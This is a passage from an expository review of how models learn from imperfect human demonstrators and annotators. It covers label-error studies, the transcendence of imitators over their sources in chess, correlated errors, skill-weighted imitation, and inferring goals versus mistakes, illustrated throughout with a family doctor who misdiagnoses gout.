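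The rule for errors applies to labels, not to individual annotators. On the Jesuit item, one annotator was no longer sure of their reason for choosing contradiction, but the label still counts as correct because the other three stood by their reasons. For a model meant to imitate that annotator, the annotator's doubt is more informative than whether the label counts as correct.

The 2025 competition used only VariErr's first-round labels for its task about whether one statement follows from another. A system therefore gets credit for predicting that the annotator will choose entailment on the Jesuit item, and loses credit for leaving it out. A fairer test would score a copy only on the labels that the person still stood by in the second round.

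A second round is expensive, though. It took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of 26 for the first. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore tested whether automatic methods could find the errors, by ranking the 878 labels from most to least suspicious:

| How the labels were ranked | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| At random | 15 |
| Labels that a small model found hardest to learn | 24 |
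| Labels that the fewest annotators chose | 42 |
| Reasons that GPT-4 found least convincing | 46 |
| Reasons that the other annotators approved least | 47 |

Rare labels were errors much more often than average, so disagreeing with other annotators is some evidence of error. But when annotators rechecked their own labels, they kept 58 of the 100 with the least support. GPT-4's top 100 contained almost as many errors as the other annotators' top 100, although its ranking was less accurate over the whole list. GPT-4 also had an advantage over the small model because it could read the reasons.

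In *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), language models took over both rounds, writing reasons for the labels and then judging them. Removing the errors they found from the training data improved a model more than removing the errors people had found. But improvement was measured by how well the model matched the spread of labels from 100 other people, so the result doesn't show that language models can tell which labels a particular person would withdraw. The language models also justified labels far too readily. Before the judging round, most of them wrote reasons for all three labels on every item, whereas the four annotators together used an average of 1.76 labels per item.

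### Splitting the variation into parts

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical framework for separating the sources of variation in labels. It has four components, which the family doctor's clinic can illustrate:

- *Item difficulty* affects everyone, as when an X-ray shows a faint shadow.
- *Annotator tendency* is a stable trait of one person, such as a lack of training that leads a doctor to misread many results.
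- *Situational noise* varies from one occasion to the next, as when a tired doctor clicks on "goitre" instead of "gout".
- *Personal interpretation* is a stable difference in what someone takes the right answer to be, such as the threshold for hypertension.

Chew and colleagues applied the framework to VariErr using two definitions of error. One counts any departure from the consensus label, and the other counts only reasons that their own author later rejected. The results were very different:

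| | Departure from consensus | Rejected by its author |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of error on ambiguous items, relative to others | 9.05 | 0.68 |
| Variation between items (standard deviation) | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Variation between annotators (standard deviation) | 0.30 | 1.19 |

Errors defined as departures from the consensus depend mostly on the item and are far more common on ambiguous items. If an error is instead an answer that the annotator rejects, it depends mostly on the annotator, and ambiguous items produce fewer of them. People tended to stand by their answers to ambiguous items even when others disagreed. Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators were interpreting the items in different but coherent ways, rather than failing to find a single correct answer.

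This conclusion warrants caution. The measure of ambiguity came from the annotations, so it is not independent of the disagreement it is supposed to explain. With only four annotators, estimates of how much annotators vary are also unreliable.

The variation between annotators is also hard to interpret. The standard deviation of 1.19 on the log-odds scale implies that an annotator one standard deviation above average rejects about 21 per cent of their own reasons, while an annotator one standard deviation below rejects about 2 per cent. The second annotator may have worked more carefully or may be less willing to admit a mistake.

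Chew and colleagues also found that certain pairs of annotators were especially likely to accept each other's reasons. This could mean that the two annotators share a perspective or, as Chew and colleagues point out, that they share a bad shortcut, such as relying too much on how many words the statements have in common.

### What a second look can miss

VariErr suggests a practical test for an answer that differs from other people's, which is to ask whether the person would withdraw it on a second look. If they would, a model of that person that leaves the answer out is closer to what they think, though not to what they did. The test doesn't settle whether a correction always needs the person's endorsement.

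The errors the test catches depend on what the person sees the second time. The family doctor would correct "goitre" at once, but she would repeat her diagnosis of the man with the swollen toe. She might change her mind if a colleague's note explained that uric acid can be normal during an attack of gout, as some people in VariErr may have changed theirs because of the other annotators' reasons.

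Until someone shows her such evidence, her settled error about gout looks the same as her disagreement about blood pressure. She stands by both diagnoses, gives a coherent reason for each and would make them again next month. The second-look test therefore works well for slips, but it identifies a settled error only when the second look includes something that changes the person's mind.

The test can also reject answers that others find reasonable. In another VariErr item, a text says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second statement says they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction and later rejected their own reason for it, but two of the other three accepted that reason. The annotator may have spotted a real mistake, since a low minimum price does not rule out a high maximum. But people can also give up a defensible answer because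 they saw that others answered differently.

Where there is an agreed standard, errors can be identified without asking annotators to reconsider their judgments. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, studied 42,611 judgments by 751 annotators of how well search results matched a query. Experts who had helped to write the guidelines checked every judgment and counted any that broke them as an error, whether or not the annotator would have defended it. A model could predict these errors moderately well. Given one wrong and one right judgment, it rated the wrong one as more likely to be an error 65 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the type of search. An annotator's recent error rate was among the best predictors, so some people made errors persistently. A company can set the standard for its own search ratings, but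 nobody has the same authority to decide whether a comment is sexist.

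## Learning from many imperfect demonstrators

When a question has a right answer, a model can sometimes avoid its demonstrators' mistakes even if no one has marked them. If most of a hundred doctors misdiagnose a patient but their wrong diagnoses differ, the right one may still be the most common. Averaging the judgments of Goldberg's 29 psychologists improved accuracy partly for this reason. A model trained on many people's decisions can gain far more accuracy, but it is no longer a copy of any one of them.

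### How an imitator can outperform its best source

*Transcendence* takes its title from the case in which a model that has only learned to imitate a group of people performs better than the best of them. The paper calls these people experts, however weak they are. Its basic setting has *k* experts, and each situation in the record is equally likely to have gone to any of them. The model doesn't know which expert acted. With unlimited data, its cross-entropy loss is lowest when it matches the average of their policies:

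$$\bar p(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i(a\mid s)$$

Let *R*(*p*) be the average reward that a policy *p* earns, such as the share of patients it diagnoses correctly. The model transcends its experts if its reward is greater than the best expert's. An exact imitator can't achieve this, because its reward is the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(p_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(p_i)$$

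If three doctors are right 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the time, the exact imitator in effect picks one of them at random for each patient and gives that doctor's answer. It is right 70 per cent of the time, less often than the best doctor.

Lowering the sampling temperature can change this. Suppose two doctors see patients with gout, and each of them usually gets it wrong, but in different ways:

| | Gout (correct) | Skin infection | Sprain |
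|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Second doctor | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Average of the two | 40% | 30% | 30% |

At a temperature close to zero, a model of the doctors' average always diagnoses gout, while a copy of either doctor never does. *Transcendence* uses a similar pair of experts and describes low-temperature sampling as a majority vote. That description is a little loose, since both doctors' first choices are wrong here. The model adds up probabilities, so a diagnosis that is everyone's second choice can win.

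The paper proves that a model transcends its experts at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing its most likely action would earn more than the best expert. It gives two cases in which this condition holds.

One case is a single expert who knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random from all the possible ones. Such an expert can be very unreliable. With ten possible diagnoses, a doctor who guesses 95 per cent of the time still gives the right one 14.5 per cent of the time and each wrong one 9.5 per cent, so a model trained on this doctor's answers would always be right at a low temperature.

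The other case is a group of specialists who are each always right in one field and guess at random elsewhere. With five such doctors and ten possible diagnoses, averaging their answer probabilities gives the right diagnosis 28 per cent and each wrong one 8 per cent, whatever the disease.

These results rely on mistakes being random guesses, which the family doctor's mistake about gout is not.

### Chess networks that outplay their teachers

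The researchers tested the theory with chess games from Lichess. They trained separate networks on the text of games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, without showing the networks the board or giving them the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

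To see where the improvement came from, the researchers compared the moves the weakest network chose in its games at temperatures of 0.001 and 1. The lower temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Moves chosen at the lower temperature matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6 per cent of the time, compared with 22.6 per cent at the higher temperature. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder at an important moment. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote removes most of those blunders.

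The researchers attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. In their view, a player rated 1000 is something like a player rated 1500 with extra random errors, but a player rated 1500 is not just a noisy version of one rated 2000. The stronger player knows things that the weaker ones don't, and a vote among the weaker ones can't supply that knowledge. The researchers also found that, in positions that occurred often, the recorded moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in the games of players rated up to 1500.

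That evidence is suggestive, but it compares only three sets of games, and frequent positions come mostly from openings and endgames. The measure also can't separate differences between players from one player's inconsistency. A simulation in the same paper gives cleaner support. Five artificial experts sorted items into ten classes, each using the correct rule with its own random distortion. A model trained on their answers outperformed the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low, but the distortions were independent by design.

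Maia, the model of typical players on which McIlroy-Young and colleagues based their personal models, shows a similar effect. The version trained on players rated around 1100 plays above that level. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing it to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players". Mistakes peculiar to individual players tend to average out, although Maia still makes plenty of human-like blunders.

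The results in *Transcendence* show that a model can remove errors, but the paper says they are not evidence of a model finding solutions that no human expert could.

### Specialists and combined knowledge

Voting is only one way for an imitator to surpass its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three: *skill denoising*, *skill selection* and *skill generalization*. They tested each by training language models on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world, so the models couldn't have learned any of the facts beforehand.

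Denoising works like a vote among the experts a model learns from. In one experiment, each simulated expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and held a false belief about each of the others, such as the wrong country for a person's birthplace. A model trained on 100 of these experts answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, models were only about as accurate as a single expert.

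On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer, while the other 80 are split among many wrong ones. If there are 20 plausible wrong answers, about four experts give each one, so the model learns the right answer because it is the most common. If the 80 all held the same false belief, the model would learn that instead.

In skill selection, the model benefits because people say more about subjects they know. Suppose one doctor gets 90 per cent of joint problems and 50 per cent of skin problems right, and a colleague's rates are the reverse. If each saw equal numbers of both, each would be right 70 per cent of the time. But each mostly sees patients in their own field, so the joint specialist handles 80 per cent of the joint cases in the record and the skin specialist handles 80 per cent of the skin cases. An exact imitator is then right 82 per cent of the time (0.8 ×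 90 + 0.2 × 50), even at a temperature of 1. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumed that every case was equally likely to go to either doctor.

For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that an exact imitator can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\big]>0,$$

where *r* is an expert's expected reward on a given question and *g* is the probability that a recorded answer to it came from that expert. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who answers it. In the example, the product is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, for both kinds of patient. In their experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

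In skill generalization, the model combines knowledge from different people. One expert might know the town where a woman was born, and another the mayor of that town. A model trained on such experts correctly named the mayor of the woman's birthplace 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it was right over 60 per cent of the time. Nobody in the training data could have given these answers, so a model that gives them is not behaving like any of its demonstrators.

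### Mistakes that people share

Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often have the same misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent. For example, doctors may have learned from the same textbook, and chess players may fall for the same trap.

Suppose the clinic trains one model on a very large number of doctors. For 85 per cent of patients, a typical doctor is right 70 per cent of the time. The other 15 per cent have gout with a normal uric acid level, and nearly all the doctors learned the family doctor's false rule:

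| Patients | Typical doctor is right | Pooled model at a temperature near zero is right |
|---|---|---|
| No shared misconception (85%) | 70% | 100% |
| Shared rule about uric acid (15%) | 10% | 0% |
| All patients | 61% | 85% |

Pooling greatly improves overall accuracy, but it makes things worse for the patients with gout, who lose even the small chance that a doctor would break the rule. Adding more doctors with the same training would not help these patients.

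*Odds Law* (2026) proves this for majority votes in general. Let *S* stand for whatever the voters have in common in a given case, including their training and the features of the case that mislead them all. Let *p*(*S*) be the probability that any one of them is right. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches

$$P\big[\,p(S)<\tfrac12\,\big].$$

In the clinic, this is 15 per cent. If shared influences make people less reliable but never wrong more often than right, a large enough majority will still be right.

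Shared influences also reduce the value of each extra voter. When the correlation between voters is *γ*, the spread of the vote is the same as it would be with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred doctors are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of doctors is worth more than ten.

Shared errors are easy to see in language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate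 models and among models from the same developer. People may share fewer errors than models that learned from much the same text, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is among doctors.

### Learning whom to discount

A vote gives careless and careful demonstrators equal weight. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduces ILEED, a method that estimates each person's skill while learning what to do. Its data must identify who performed each action, but not who is skilled or which actions were right.

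ILEED gives each demonstrator *i* a skill level between 0 and 1 in each situation *s*:

$$\rho_i(s)=\sigma\big(\langle f(s),\,\omega_i\rangle\big)$$

Here *f*(*s*) is a list of numbers that measure how much each of several skills matters in the situation, and *ω_i* is a list of numbers that measure how good the person is at each skill. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

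The method then assumes that people act well in proportion to their skill and otherwise choose at random:

$$p_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,p^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

The method is meant to learn the best policy, *p*\*, and |*A*| is the number of possible actions. (For continuous movements, a less skilled person's actions vary more widely around the best ones.) Training adjusts *p*\*, *f* and the *ω_i* together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every skill level is 1, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning.

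The effect is a weighted vote, as in Dawid and Skene's method. With ten possible diagnoses, a doctor with a skill level of 0.9 outweighs three colleagues, but not four, who have skill levels of 0.2 and agree on a different diagnosis.

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 per cent on average and up to 60 per cent. The advantage was largest when most demonstrators were very unskilled. In a simulated grid with obstacles, one of ten demonstrators almost always acted well and the other nine almost always acted at random. ILEED earned a reward of 0.91 out of a maximum of about 1, while behaviour cloning earned 0.18.

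The gains were smaller with real people. Six people of varying skill steered a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of their demonstrations, ILEED succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 61.6 per cent for a strong form of behaviour cloning. When both methods learned from all six people, they tied at 78 per cent.

ILEED could also rank people by skill. The researchers divided chess players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED the players' moves from king-and-pawn endgames, but not their ratings. Its skill estimates put the five groups in the correct order, rising from .921 for the weakest to .933 for the strongest.

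In these three experiments, the researchers gave each demonstrator a single skill level, because letting it vary by situation had not helped. Only a fourth experiment used the full formula, with three simulated demonstrators who each mastered one of three tasks and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, well above the best demonstrator's 0.44. When all three demonstrators were good at every task, ILEED scored slightly below them (0.89 against 0.94).

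ILEED's main weakness is its assumption that errors are random. Its formula spreads errors evenly over all diagnoses, so if six of ten doctors hold the false rule about uric acid, it cannot represent them as making the same mistake. It would treat the four who diagnose gout correctly as unskilled, as Dawid and Skene's method treated the outvoted family doctor, unless those four had shown much greater skill on similar patients.

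### Later methods

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that errors are random. Its method, LEOS-IL, models each demonstrator's record as a mixture of actions from a good policy and a bad one, in unknown proportions. The bad policy can have any pattern, so the mistakes can be systematic.

The method relies on people making these mistakes at different rates. If 5 per cent of one person's actions and 15 per cent of another's come from the good policy, good actions are three times as common in the second person's record, and bad actions are slightly less common. A network that learns to guess who performed an action therefore also learns something about whether the action is good, even though most actions in both records are bad.

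But the records alone don't show which of the two kinds of action is good. LEOS-IL settles this by showing an expert a few examples. The researchers used five, though one worked about as well. With this outside information, the method can correct mistakes that most of the demonstrators share, which no vote among them can do.

In tests on four simulated walking, running and swimming robots, LEOS-IL outperformed ILEED by a wide margin. On the four-legged "Ant", with demonstrators whose share of good actions ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, LEOS-IL earned a reward of about 6,085 and ILEED about 1,428. LEOS-IL did almost as well when no demonstrator's share was above 15 per cent. Part of its advantage came from being able to try out its policy in the simulator, whereas ILEED learned only from the recordings.

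The demonstrators also fit the method's assumptions exactly, because they all drew on the same good policy and the same bad one. Real doctors have many separate false beliefs, and they also differ in ways that are not errors. If the clearest division in a clinic's records were between doctors who follow American and European guidelines on blood pressure, the method might find that division and leave an expert to decide which side was bad.

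Other researchers try to improve the data by leaving some demonstrations out. *CUPID* (2025) estimates how each demonstration affects the trained robot's success, and finds that the demonstrations people judge to be high quality are not always the most useful for training. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) score a demonstration by how much it reduces the model's loss on a separate set of demonstrations, and report consistent improvements over earlier selection methods. This score depends on whose demonstrations are in the separate set. If they all came from the family doctor, the method would favour training examples that help predict her behaviour, including her mistakes.

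Training on all the demonstrations is hard to beat. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, tested several selection methods, including their own version of CUPID's, on 300 successful demonstrations of the square nut task. A robot trained on all of them succeeded 79.7 per cent of the time. Training on a random half lowered this to 70.7 per cent, and training on the shortest half to 76.5 per cent. The best selection kept three-quarters of the demonstrations and reached 82.4 per cent. No selection was significantly better than using all the data, although the results don't rule out a modest benefit. Demonstrations by less skilled people probably still teach a robot something useful, such as how to recover from an awkward position.

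### Two uses for a name

ILEED and the demonstrator-conditioned models of chess players both use labels that identify who acted. A conditioned model uses them to reproduce each player, so a player's odd move is information about how that player plays. ILEED uses them to estimate how reliable each demonstrator is, and the same odd move lowers that estimate. After training, users of a conditioned model still have to specify whom to imitate, while users of ILEED discard the labels and keep only *p*\*.

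*CHSM8* (2026), a recent example of using identity to reproduce how a person plays, describes separate models of 14 elite chess players, each fine-tuned from a general model on that player's moves. The personal models predicted moves better than the general model for 13 of the 14 players, by at most 3.2 percentage points, and their playing strength stayed within 40 rating points of the general model's. Fine-tuning was meant to make each model more like its player, which didn't require making it stronger.

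ILEED does contain a formula for each demonstrator's policy, *p_i*, but it would make a poor copy of the person because it represents only how often they depart from the best policy. Even at the lowest skill level, with ten diagnoses to choose from, it would predict that the family doctor calls gout a skin infection 10 per cent of the time, when she actually does so 90 per cent of the time. The formula can represent her slips, but not her settled errors or her views on blood pressure.

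### What pooling erases

A pooled model loses legitimate differences along with mistakes. Suppose six of the clinic's ten doctors follow the European threshold for hypertension and the other four, including the family doctor, follow the American one. For the woman whose blood pressure is 134 over 84, a pooled model at a low temperature always gives the majority's answer, so its output never reflects the American threshold.

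Sampling at a temperature of 1 doesn't restore the minority's standard, because the pooled model would diagnose hypertension in a random 40 per cent of patients with this reading. That matches the clinic's overall rate but not the behaviour of any individual doctor, since each of the ten makes the same decision for every such patient.

Chess players notice a similar loss of variety. One Lichess member complained on the site's forum that the Maia programs played the same openings every time, and asked for a version that chose at random among the three most popular moves. That would bring back some variety, but a real player's choice of opening is also tied to how they play the rest of the game.

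In physical tasks, blending styles can produce an action that nobody would take. If half the demonstrators reach around a bottle on the left and half on the right, a model that averages their movements will knock it over. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) measured how much the shapes of people's movements varied in robot demonstrations. Some variety improved the robot's performance by teaching it to cope with more starting positions. Too much variety often hurt performance because the robot chose the wrong strategy for the situation or mixed incompatible ones, especially near contact with an object.

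A model can also switch between people halfway through a task. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) notes that ordinary imitation captures the variety of single actions but can miss the variety of whole sequences. For example, a chess model trained on many players' games might start an attack as one player would and then retreat as another would. To address this, the paper's method gives the model a learned code for the style of each sequence and keeps that code fixed throughout the sequence.

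Keeping track of identity or style in this way lets a model serve both purposes. A clinic with a demonstrator-conditioned model could average its predictions for all ten doctors to find the most likely diagnosis, or use its prediction for the family doctor alone to estimate what she would say.

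## Correcting one person's behaviour while staying close to it

A pooled model of the clinic's ten doctors may make fewer mistakes than they do, but it doesn't behave like any one of them. Suppose the clinic wants to keep the family doctor's way of practising, including her threshold for hypertension, and remove only her false rule about uric acid. Her record doesn't show which of her habits are mistakes. Methods for correcting one person therefore need something besides the record, such as an assumption about what she was trying to do, some cases with known answers, or a separate estimate of how good each action is.

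### Inferring what the person wanted

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the goal that best explains someone's behaviour. It expresses this goal as a *reward function*, which gives each action in each situation a number. If a program could work out the doctor's goal, a more competent planner could pursue it without her mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000 and argued that a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a full list of what to do in each situation.

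To infer a goal from actions, a program needs an assumption about how people get from one to the other. The usual assumption is that they are *noisily rational*, which means that they choose better options more often but not always:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;e^{\alpha\,U(s,a)}$$

Here *U*(*s*, *a*) is the value to the person of taking action *a* in situation *s*, including its later consequences, and *α* is how reliably they choose better actions. They choose at random when *α* = 0 and almost always choose the best action when *α* is very high.

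This assumption copes well with slips. If the doctor enters "gout" 499 times and "goitre" once for similar patients, the program infers that she strongly prefers "gout" and treats the other entry as noise. Her settled error is another matter. She diagnoses a skin infection in nine out of ten patients like the man with the swollen toe, so

$$e^{\alpha\,(U_{\text{infection}}-U_{\text{gout}})}=9.$$

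Whatever the value of *α*, the program infers that she values the wrong diagnosis more than the right one. A perfect planner with these values would never diagnose gout in such patients, so it would do worse than she does. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

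It helps to look for one goal that covers many situations. Over ten years, most of the doctor's diagnoses fit the goal of naming the right disease, and her diagnoses of patients with gout stand out as exceptions. But someone has to include that goal among the candidates and decide to treat the exceptions as errors rather than as part of what she wants.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

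*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observed behaviour can settle whether an action was a mistake. The paper gives the example of a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which would give him four of a kind. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think four tens improbable, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. If he does have them, Alice has made a mistake in the first case but not in the second.

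The general argument describes a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. A pair explains the person's policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output *π*. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

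Here are three explanations of the family doctor, with what each implies for a corrected copy:

| Her goal | Her errors | What a corrected copy tells the man with gout |
|---|---|---|
| To give the right diagnosis | She believes a false rule about uric acid | Gout |
| To do exactly what she does | None | Skin infection |
| To give the wrong diagnosis | She pursues her goal backwards, and so is usually right by accident | Anything but gout |

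The third explanation fits her record as well as the first, although it is absurd. If *p* and *R* explain someone's behaviour, so does the opposite reward function, −*R*, combined with a planner that negates any reward function it is given and then applies *p*. A copy corrected on this basis would misdiagnose all of her patients.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the third explanation is about as simple as the first. The second is probably simpler than either, because it needs only a description of what the doctor does, while the first must also specify which of her habits are errors and how strongly each one affects her. That the second is simpler is a conjecture,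 which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments, but their proof for the reversed pair doesn't depend on it.

People still judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share what they call *normative assumptions*, which we did not get from observing behaviour. They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. If Alice reasoned only from the cards and not from Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. If the doctor had written "uric acid normal, so not gout" in the file, that would be similar evidence that she was trying to identify the disease and had a false belief.

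### Assumptions that can break the tie

Evans and colleagues build in assumptions about which mistakes people make. Their program allows for false beliefs and giving in to temptation, and it infers these weaknesses together with the person's preferences. It represents temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value. Someone who discounts like this may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

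In one test, a simulated person chose a doughnut shop on two days out of three. On the other day, the person went to a vegetarian café by a longer route that avoided passing a doughnut shop, which suggests an effort to avoid temptation. A noisily rational model infers that the person prefers doughnuts, whereas Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café.

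The researchers also showed the three choices to 50 people, and 54 per cent (plus or minus 7 points) thought the person preferred the café, which is barely distinguishable from an even split. This shows that the program's uncertainty resembles people's, but it doesn't show that either is right.

Another approach is to fix the goal and infer the errors. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) did this for simulated drivers in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. The drivers' goal was to reach a destination without hitting anything, but each tended to overlook ice, traffic cones or parked cars. Because the program was given this goal, it could attribute driving across ice to inattention rather than to a preference for ice.

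Across 1,000 simulated drivers, the program estimated the tendency to ignore cones more accurately than the tendency to ignore parked cars. Drivers lost 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. In this model, people pay attention to whatever matters for their plan, so even a driver with a bias against noticing parked cars usually notices them. The more dangerous bias is therefore less visible in behaviour. If this also holds for real people, the mistakes most worth correcting may be among the hardest to find in a record of someone's behaviour.

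Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested the assumption that people's foresight is limited and varies with the situation. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method predicted the pedestrians' actions with 64.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.9 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. For the drivers, accuracy rose from 62.9 to 71.8 per cent.

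That is good evidence that limited foresight helps explain what people do. It is weaker evidence that Kim and colleagues found the right goals, since a different combination of goals and errors could lead to the same predictions.

People who are still learning may reveal more about their goals, because their mistakes should fade with practice while their goals stay the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case mathematically. It gives guarantees for some methods of inferring a learner's goals and proves that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This approach is unlikely to help much with the family doctor, because she has been making the same mistake about gout for years.

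It may also be possible to improve on someone's behaviour without working out exactly what they want. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people often settle for results that are good enough. A beginner may accept any landing of a simulated spacecraft that avoids a crash, however slow or jerky. Their method looks for behaviour that would exceed the person's own standard, without first estimating that standard. Shah and colleagues report that the method produced acceptable behaviour much more often than earlier imitation methods. But it relies on the person having sometimes done well, so it may not help with the doctor's usual diagnosis of the swollen toe, which she considers acceptable.

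### Repairing the demonstrations

Other methods correct the recorded actions without considering goals. Sagheb and Losey's *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) assumes that a person's demonstrations all express one fairly simple policy, which the person's errors make look more complicated. Their method, Counter-BC, lets the model replace each recorded action with a nearby one if that makes the whole record easier to explain.

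For each recorded action *a* in situation *s*, let *C*(*s*, *a*) be the set of all actions within a distance *Δ* of it. The loss is

$$L=\sum_{(s,a)}\;\sum_{a'\in C(s,a)}-\hat\pi(a'\mid s)\,\log \pi(a'\mid s),$$

where *π* is the model's policy and *π̂* is the same policy restricted to the set and rescaled to add up to one. The loss is low when the model confidently chooses an action anywhere inside the set. When *Δ* is zero, the set contains only the recorded action and the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning.

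Suppose a driver takes the same bend three times and turns the wheel by 8, 10 and 13 degrees. Behaviour cloning would learn to vary the angle. With *Δ* set to 3 degrees, any angle from 10 to 11 is close enough to all three turns, so Counter-BC can learn one of those angles.

Sagheb and Losey tested the method with 20 people, who each spent two minutes using a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey. The participants sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained robots on samples of 200 to 3,200 recorded actions, with 50 test runs for each method. Robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than those trained with behaviour cloning or with two other methods for imperfect data. One of these was a version of ILEED, which estimates demonstrators' skill, but it was at a disadvantage because it had no information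 about who made each recording.

The robot trained on pooled data did not copy any one player, but the method would work the same way on a single person's record, where it would mainly remove that person's slips. If a driver always turns the wheel 20 degrees where 10 would be right, Counter-BC would not correct this to 10, because 20 is already a simple and consistent explanation. A larger *Δ* wouldn't fix this, and it could remove subtle adjustments the driver makes on purpose. Sagheb and Losey found that when *Δ* is much larger than the person's errors, the method can do worse than plain behaviour cloning.

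### Learning how one teacher goes wrong

To correct a habitual error, a method needs information about the right answer. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) describes a system, MIND MELD, that gets this information from a set of practice cases. The system is for teachers who watch a robot and show what it should have done at each moment. These teachers have habits such as turning the steering wheel too far or reacting late.

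MIND MELD learns a vector for each teacher that represents these habits. A neural network takes this vector and a stretch of the teacher's corrections, and predicts the difference between each correction and the right one. Subtracting this difference repairs the correction. If someone always turns the wheel 5 degrees too far, the system learns to subtract about 5 degrees, even though their corrections are perfectly consistent.

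In the main experiment, 34 people watched 12 recorded drives in a simulator and turned a steering wheel to show how the car should have steered towards an orange ball. A path-planning program supplied the right answers. On a drive held back from training, MIND MELD improved the participants' corrections by 63 per cent. The learned vectors also correlated with how much people oversteered or understeered (−.69) and with how late or early they reacted (.70). Schrum and colleagues had not yet used the repaired corrections to train a car, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the car would drive.

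The clinic could do something similar by asking the family doctor to diagnose a hundred old cases with confirmed diagnoses. If these included patients with gout and normal uric acid, a model could learn that her diagnosis of a skin infection is unreliable when uric acid is normal. When she makes that diagnosis in a new patient with normal uric acid, the model could raise the probability of gout, and it could leave her other diagnoses unchanged.

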